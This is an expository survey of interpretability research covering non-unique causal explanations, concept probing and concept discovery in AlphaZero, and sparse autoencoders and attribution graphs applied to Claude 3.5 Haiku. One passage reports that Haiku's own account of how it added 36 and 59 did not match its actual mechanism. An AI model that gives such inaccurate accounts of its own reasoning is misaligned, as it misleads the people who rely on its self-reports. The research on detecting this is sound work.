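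Even a useful explanation needs a control experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon, the one in the paper's title, in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons. Similarly, a simple classifier can extract some information about whether a film review is favourable from a language model with random weights. The paper recommends also applying every method to randomised networks, and reporting all the explanations that pass this test instead of picking one.

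### Stricter criteria

Others hope to restore uniqueness by adding criteria that an explanation must meet, such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images, so no preference that treats both sides alike can choose between them.

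Three papers from 2026 add further requirements. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under intervention even when we don't know where the network represents each step, and it uses a stricter definition that assigns each step a separate block of variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* also requires separate blocks, penalises explanations that ignore real causal influences, and changes several steps at once to reveal interactions. It acknowledges that these measures reduce contrived matches but don't eliminate them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and criticises it for giving only a yes or a no even though explanations can be partly right.

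Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether circuits in real language models are unique. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions. In one, the model had to identify Simba from *The Lion King* before it could reach the answer, Scar. Inserting the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions, and for 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative.

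He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *Same behavior, different mechanism* and got a more definite answer. They studied attention heads, the units that carry out a transformer's attention, in models that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They called a set of heads sufficient if inserting its activations from another sentence made the model give that sentence's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. In each of five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, no single head was sufficient, but exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads, although all six models were about equally accurate.

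With a strict rule and complete access to the network, the researchers were left with one smallest circuit. They had no chemistry to rule out the other pairs of heads, but they could test them all. In larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule out every pair. This kind of result shows which heads are enough, but not what they compute. It also depends on the threshold. When the threshold is 95 per cent instead of 90, some of the five models, which differ only in their random seeds, need three heads instead of two.

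## Chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

People fully understood addition and XOR before any network learned them, so they could learn little from studying those networks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays chess better than any person and learned without using human games. If networks form concepts that people lack, AlphaZero is a good place to look for them.

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these numbers to explore promising continuations and choose a move. Training starts from random weights, and at first the network rates all opening moves about equally. The program then plays against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the result of each game. Because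 the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's initial predictions, so training the network to match them improves it, which in turn makes the search stronger.

Programmers built expert knowledge into earlier chess engines, such as the value of a queen. What AlphaZero learned depended only on the rules of chess, the network's architecture and the training procedure.

### Looking for concepts that have names

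McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argued in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that if the representations in a network like AlphaZero don't resemble human concepts at all, people will have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of its decisions.

In the published version of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2022) treated a concept as a rule that gives every position a number. For example, one concept is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. More complicated concepts, such as king safety, came from the formulas that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

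For each concept they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the activations z in one layer:

prediction = w · z + b.

Training the probe sets the numbers w and b but does not change the network. A penalty keeps most entries of w at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the result into a probability. McGrath and colleagues fitted the probes to up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of the network's training. They also probed the raw input and a network with random weights. These comparisons showed how much of the accuracy was due to the network's training.

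Probes could read many human chess concepts from the trained network. They often did badly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, their accuracy rose quickly across the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and levelled off in the later ones.

McGrath and colleagues also studied which concepts matter to AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. They predicted that estimate from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. By about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting piece values had converged on the ones that players commonly use. Among broader concepts, material (the total value of a player's pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000.

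Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He described a similar order of learning. The version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, mainly because it accounted for the value of the pieces. Later versions were better at predicting which attacks on a king would succeed.

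These results count against the idea that a network without physical constraints will divide up its task in ways that match no human concept. Such agreement isn't guaranteed in chess. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that people invent a game's concepts for that game's purposes, so it is less clear that other minds would converge on them than on concepts like "dog" or "table". AlphaZero and human players may have converged because they play by the same rules, under which a player who ignores material usually loses. If so, the task narrowed the range of useful concepts, much as the requirement to adapt narrowed the range of workable biochemical circuits.

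But the task did not determine everything the networks learned. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave about 90 per cent of their probability to one reply, and the remaining two gave nearly as much to the other.

### What the probes could not find

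McGrath and colleagues could probe only for concepts that somebody had already written down, and they saw signs that their list was incomplete. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stopped rising or fell in the later layers. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, then less closely. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

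Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They call the deeper representations alien. However, the later layers have to choose a move, so accuracy may drop simply because they discard information the network no longer needs, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

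Even a successful probe may match a human concept only roughly. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's formula can leave out such upcoming losses because Stockfish always searches to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead. They also acknowledge that such probing shows correlation, so it cannot establish that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

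### Extracting concepts without naming them

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the concepts that the probes had missed. They had released a first version in 2023 as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and they assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations.

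To find knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they took two versions of it that were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61 per cent. They kept positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. A concept could be something that good play increases, such as the activity of the pieces. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a list of numbers v that makes

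|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible, on condition that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the lines they compared. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse line. (The inequality has to hold by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it.) For things that good play avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

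Suppose a layer had only two neurons. In one comparison, the preferred line's activation is higher than the worse line's by 1 on the first neuron and by 2 on the second. In another, it is higher by 1 on the first but lower by 2 on the second. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0), which gives the second neuron no weight because its activation doesn't consistently rise or fall with better play.

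Schut and colleagues chose to keep v small and to assume that concepts are directions, which are rules like the ones that limit explanations of the XOR networks. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that AlphaZero represents in other ways.

Schut and colleagues concentrated on two late layers in which AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games covered 7,857. In the other, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take these differences as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. However, the differences are only about 5 and 3 per cent, and the number of directions is a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

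### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

The search produced many candidate directions. Some represented familiar concepts and others applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

They first tested whether AlphaZero could teach each candidate concept to another network. They collected more positions in which v satisfied the same inequalities and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

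In the published examples, students learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v by combining a limited number of the main directions from human games, and then the same number from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score was

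error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they allowed. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original ones after both filters. A positive score means that, when AlphaZero's network processes both sets of games, AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the sample of grandmaster games does, though a person may still have had the idea before.

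### The grandmasters' scores

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, and assigned each a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. In the second, they studied the same positions along with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new positions for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the positions between the first and third phases, and didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

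| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the positions, White is about to play move nine. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

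That pawn is decisive. In AlphaZero's continuation, Black castles, placing the king near the advanced pawn. After some exchanges in the centre, Black's knight jumps to g4. White captures the knight, lets a bishop take the queen, then captures the bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop together at six, and White gets no immediate win in return. White just keeps developing pieces, but is better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

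Chess players can follow every step of this plan once they see it, and provoking a weakness is an old idea. The concept that connects this position with others is harder to describe. In another example of it, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, and solved none of the four positions for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They also found it related to familiar concepts such as space, but they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common.

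### How much the scores show

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least about 0.3, because eight gains and two losses vary too much for the smaller figure. The average gain is still more than twice the larger one. A cruder test counts only whether each score rose or fell, leaving out the three that didn't change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the other ten scores would rise about one time in 18.

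The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games might have improved too, by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas and are therefore less susceptible to the effect. They had included a comparison with random positions when they taught the networks. They call the human part a proof of concept and say that a larger study is necessary.

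The study gives no estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that one network could teach another, and this teachability filter probably favoured concepts that people could learn too. The 97.6 per cent that Schut and colleagues discarded at that stage are not all beyond human understanding, since many were familiar or useless.

### Two principles of explanatory optimism

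Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a strong and a weak version of their optimism about interpretability. Under the strong principle, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if it contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle covers only most of the important behaviour. Under both principles, people can have as much time as they need, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

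The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, any mind that can explain things in general may be able to understand any other mind in its class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define these classes and to decide how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. They say that interpretability researchers should consider working on something else if they find a convincing argument against the weak principle.

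The grandmaster study supports a more modest claim than either principle, which is that people can learn some useful concepts they had not picked up from centuries of chess. Supporting the weak principle would require knowing what share of important concepts people can understand, and the filters make that share impossible to calculate. A single alien concept would refute the strong principle, but the five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve are not good candidates. The players had only four examples of each concept and a fixed amount of time, and they could not ask AlphaZero how it would respond to the moves they preferred.

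Learning a concept is also different from being able to explain it. The grandmasters could have picked up a feel for AlphaZero's style that lets them guess its moves without knowing why it makes them. Their scores show that they could predict its moves in new positions somewhat better than before. But no one asked them to predict how AlphaZero would play if its network were altered, which would be a stricter test of whether they understood its mechanism.

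Whether people can learn AlphaZero's concepts also depends on which people try. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn them. A concept that only four people in the world can grasp is still within human understanding, but interpretability researchers would find it hard to work with.

### New words for machine concepts

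The grandmasters learned from examples because the method produces no descriptions. Schut and colleagues note that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining such terms. Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies. The three researchers assume that people and machines have different concepts, so they see interpretability as a communication problem. New words could name machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. To show this is feasible, they made one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers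 more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a further test, in which the model had to explain the new words. The researchers gave each word an embedding and trained that embedding until the word had the intended effect. One word started with a copy of the embedding for "single" and, after training, worked as a request for incorrect answers. The researchers then asked the model questions about the kind of answer the word called for, and a second model, Gemini, summarised the replies. The summary correctly identified the word's effect, although for some words, some of the questions got no useful reply.

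The new words also worked well in combination. The researchers asked for various combinations of short, numerical and "likely" answers. The new words succeeded more often than the usual method of putting a few examples in the prompt, especially when the combination included "likely", the most complex of the three concepts.

In these tests, the researchers had decided what each word should do before they trained it, so they could tell whether the model described it correctly. They would have no known answer to check against for a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move. They could instead test whether reading the description improves someone's predictions of what the model does in new cases more than reading a description of something else does.

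## What has been found inside large language models

AlphaZero was trained for a single aim, so Schut and colleagues could find promising directions in its activations by comparing good play with worse play. Language models handle text on almost any subject, and no single score shows which of their directions matter. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to find candidate features, then try to work out what each one means.

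### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most common tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. It learns to copy the activations in one part of a model by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. An encoder turns the activations h into this list, z, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of directions:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction d has length 1 and represents one feature. The matching z is never negative and gives the feature's strength. Training makes

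‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of text. The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. The penalty adds up the features' strengths instead of counting the active ones because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, a count gives gradient descent almost nothing to work with. It doesn't change when a strength changes slightly. Another version, called TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features.

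The method assumes that features are directions whose effects add up, and that only a few are present at a time. The penalty also influences which features it finds. Take the earlier example of two neurons that store three features in directions 120 degrees apart. When the first two features occur together, the activations are

(1, 0) + (−½, √3/2) = (½, √3/2).

An autoencoder that has learned the three original directions needs two features of strength 1 to copy this, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has also learned a fourth direction, (½, √3/2), it needs just one feature of strength 1, and the penalty is λ. So if the two features often occur together, training can reduce the penalty by creating a feature for the combination, even though the network stores them separately.

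Barez and colleagues describe a feature that activates on words starting with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the first feature's direction. Someone who relied on the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

### How an attribution graph traces their effects

An autoencoder describes activations at one place in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict a layer of neurons' output from that layer's input, again using only a few features at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder whose features can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Substituting these features for the model's neurons gives what they call a replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released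 in October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token (a word or part of a word).

The researchers then adjust the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt. They fix the attention at the values it had in the original model, along with some scaling factors, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to copy. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An earlier feature s contributes

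aₛ · w

to a later feature, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the direct paths between the two. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They also group similar features by hand.

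A graph made with attention fixed can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. The graph normally leaves out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature. The method also assumes that the replacement model works the same way as the original. The researchers check this by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph.

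*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a direct and an indirect path with the same effect form one of the feed-forward loops in Alon's classification of biological circuits.

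### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition was an especially good test because there are only 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all of them. These plots show exactly when each feature is active on this task.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Only 95 is within five of 92 and ends in 5. A third path, with intermediate precision, also contributes.

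Ameisen and colleagues tested this account in Haiku by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path would fail, but it did not reliably predict the answer.

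A general feature for a sum needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, provide. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's input is u(a) + v(b), where u(a) depends only on the first number and v(b) only on the second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both above the threshold. The same four terms also make up u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4), so at least one of these must be above the threshold too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

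Biochemists used similar reasoning in the 1950s, when they inferred from the energy of chemical bonds that making a protein required an intermediate. In Haiku, the constraint comes from how the network combines its inputs, not from a physical law.

The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. They also found the feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end.

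### Is this an alien way to add?

Haiku's method combines two familiar techniques. Many people memorise the sums of single digits, and many estimate the size of an answer. It is unfamiliar to do both at once and combine the results without carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the method contains no alien concepts, since anyone who can add can learn it in a few minutes.

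Asking the model would still not reveal this method. When researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Yet the graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add by a different process. Claude's familiar account was wrong, and people needed an unfamiliar one to predict the effects of interventions.

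Later studies found mixed evidence that models can report accurately on themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, even without being trained to do so. But Song and colleagues found that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

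Researchers have also found more than one good description of how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found similar rules of thumb in individual neurons, which makes it less likely that Haiku's paths are an artifact of the transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead started from the way models represent numbers, and found waves like those in the small networks that learned modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of that method, but some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, can't be described as waves. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

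Even for addition, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features using only examples of ordinary text. For instance, they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They found the error in plots of all 10,000 sums. Nobody can make such a complete plot for features that seem to concern harmful requests or uncertainty, so mistakes in those labels are harder to detect.

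### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including addition, and that even these graphs revealed only a small fraction of the mechanism. The researchers present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, not as a representative sample.

Other measurements show roughly how much is missing. In Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised copying error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5 per cent, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. The researchers tested it on prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, to leave out trivial predictions. Small errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so a replacement model that copies most of the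 activations may still fail to reproduce most of the original's behaviour.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how much of the influence in the graph came from features and how much from copying errors. Features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important points, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt.

The replacement model can also produce the same output as the original model but compute it differently. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

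Some failures come directly from the method's assumptions. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had recognised the right date, because that step depended on attention. The researchers had to look beyond the graph to find features that seem to mark the correct option. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. The graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely copying error, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

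Ameisen and colleagues think some of the unexplained part consists of concepts that the transcoder is too small to have features for, so it need not be alien. Larger transcoders copied the activations more accurately, which supports their view. But some of the error could come from computations that don't consist of a few directions added together, and we can't tell the two apart from the size of the error.

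Larger transcoders take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The number of weights also grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because each feature can contribute to every later layer. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the method remained intractable for the largest models, and they listed only a few studies that had used it since 2025. Researchers therefore understand how Haiku adds numbers much better than they understand most of what newer and more capable models do.

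### Different features from the same model

If a model has one true set of features and autoencoders can find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

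Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose paired features across autoencoders to maximise the average similarity within pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent.

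Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Features found by several autoencoders were easier to describe on average, but some of the unshared ones also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it distinguished text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. The feature paired with it in another autoencoder responded instead to characters inside longer words.

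The percentage of shared features depends on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Autoencoders with more features shared a smaller proportion of them, while longer training increased the proportion. Those trained with a penalty on feature strengths shared more than those that kept a fixed number of features, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. The test is also strict, because two autoencoders could divide a broad concept differently and still represent the same information. Barez and colleagues note that broader groups of related features may be more consistent than individual ones.

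The language model was the same in each comparison, so the disagreement is evidence about the autoencoders, not evidence that the model itself is disorganised or alien. It does mean that requiring accurate copying and sparsity is not enough to single out one set of features. Features from a single autoencoder are therefore a less secure starting point than the chemical bond lengths Pauling relied on, since two laboratories that measure the same bond should get nearly the same length.

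One reason for the disagreement is mathematical. Suppose each activation vector combines a few directions from a fixed set. Barez and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if training recovers those directions, apart from their order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. When they overlap more, different combinations can produce the same activations, like the single feature and the pair of features that both gave (½, √3/2). Superposition makes overlap unavoidable, and related concepts probably increase it.

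Researchers can reduce the overlap by retraining the language model together with its autoencoder, as Miller and colleagues did in 2026. This makes the features easier to recover, but they belong to the retrained model, not the original.

### Why nameable features don't settle the question

Many features that autoencoders and transcoders find have meanings people can name. This does not show that networks divide up their work in ways that match human concepts, because the method favours features that are easy to name. Training an autoencoder or transcoder rewards features that are active on few inputs, and a feature that responds to a narrow range of text is easier to label than one that is slightly active on everything. Researchers then label the features whose examples have something obvious in common and concentrate on the graphs they can follow.

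Suppose that half of a model's computation consisted of sparse, familiar features and the other half consisted of small changes spread across thousands of directions. A transcoder would find the first half, but it would count much of the second as copying error or split it into features that are hard to label. Either way, researchers could publish many clear examples. To estimate how much of the model is legible, they would need to know what share of the computation those examples cover, which the available measurements only partly show.

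The results are still informative, because the training objective rewards sparsity, not meaning, yet many of the sparse directions correspond to things like Texas or numbers ending in 6. The interventions are stronger evidence, since the transcoder's training did not require that swapping Texas for California would make the model output California's capital. These experiments show that some of the model's computation uses parts that people recognise, but they can't show that most of it does.

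Several quite different methods produce usable features, which is another reason for caution. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers reported in 2026 that two older techniques could perform about as well as sparse autoencoders in at least some evaluations. One builds activations from parts that can only be added, and the other looks for statistically independent signals. If methods with different assumptions all produce features that people can label, being able to label a feature is weak evidence that the model itself uses it.

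Barez and colleagues treat this as a question of ontology, or what really exists in the model. Calling a feature a "borzoi detector", after the dog breed, partly reflects a human choice about how specific the description should be. They leave open whether researchers should expect one correct account or accept several. Counting the explanations for the tiny XOR networks raised the same problem, but researchers could at least list the candidates for those networks.

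A more practical test is whether looking inside a model helps someone predict what it will do. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations, including other models trained to describe those activations in words. Barez and colleagues report that these agents were no better at predicting the model's behaviour in altered situations than agents that had only read its conversations. The tools may be poor, so the activations could still contain useful information. But the result shows that a readable description of a model's activations doesn't always help someone predict its behaviour.

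### Too much learned information to summarise

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a different reason why large networks are hard to explain. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, they argue that trained networks contain a lot of information about a complicated world, much of which can't be compressed into anything a person could grasp.

Lillicrap and Kording use games to illustrate how hard some skills are to summarise. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Players have written many instructional books, but however many rules they list, the ones they leave out still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system that does a broad range of things at a human level to be even harder to summarise than one that only plays Go or only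 recognises images. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No short principle implies all this, and people have similar knowledge about thousands of other things.

On this view, a network could be impossible to summarise even if each piece of its knowledge were familiar. Physical laws would make little difference. A brain obeys the laws of chemistry and runs on limited energy, but Lillicrap and Kording think that what it has learned is just as hard to compress. They consider a trained image-recognition network far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have complete access to it. They think most of biology differs from brains and trained networks because its information is limited. A human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and a cell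 has a limited number of types of ion channel and chemical messenger.

This fits several of the cases. The alpha helix, the circuits that adapt and the crustacean stomach rhythm all work without learning thousands of facts. A network that adds modulo 113 has only one rule to learn, and people were able to explain it. But even 30 million features don't fully reproduce Haiku's activations, and reading their labels at ten seconds each, for 2,000 hours a year, would take one person more than 40 years.

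But the amount of information can't be the whole explanation, because small systems can also be hard to explain if their parts interact in obscure ways or if the evidence doesn't determine what the parts are. Thompson's chip needed only 1,800 bits to set it up, yet he and Layzell still couldn't explain how it timed a pulse. The chip also relied on details of the silicon that those bits don't describe. The XOR networks were far simpler than any language model, yet researchers found thousands of explanations for them.

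A system can contain a lot of information and still be easy to understand. A telephone directory can't be reduced to a few rules, but anyone can see how it is organised and look up a number. Haiku's path from Dallas to Austin suggests that some of its knowledge may be organised similarly. The researchers could swap in another state and get its capital, so they didn't need a separate theory for each state. If most of a model worked like this, people could understand any part they needed without being able to summarise the whole. But Lindsey and colleagues found many parallel paths even in simple cases, so it is unclear how far the comparison applies.

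Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the things that can be stated briefly, such as a network's architecture, learning rule and training objective. Knowing these helps people build networks, but it often doesn't show which mechanism a particular network has learned. Networks trained in the same way to play chess learned different replies in the Ruy Lopez, and networks trained to add used different frequencies. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer still has to look inside it.

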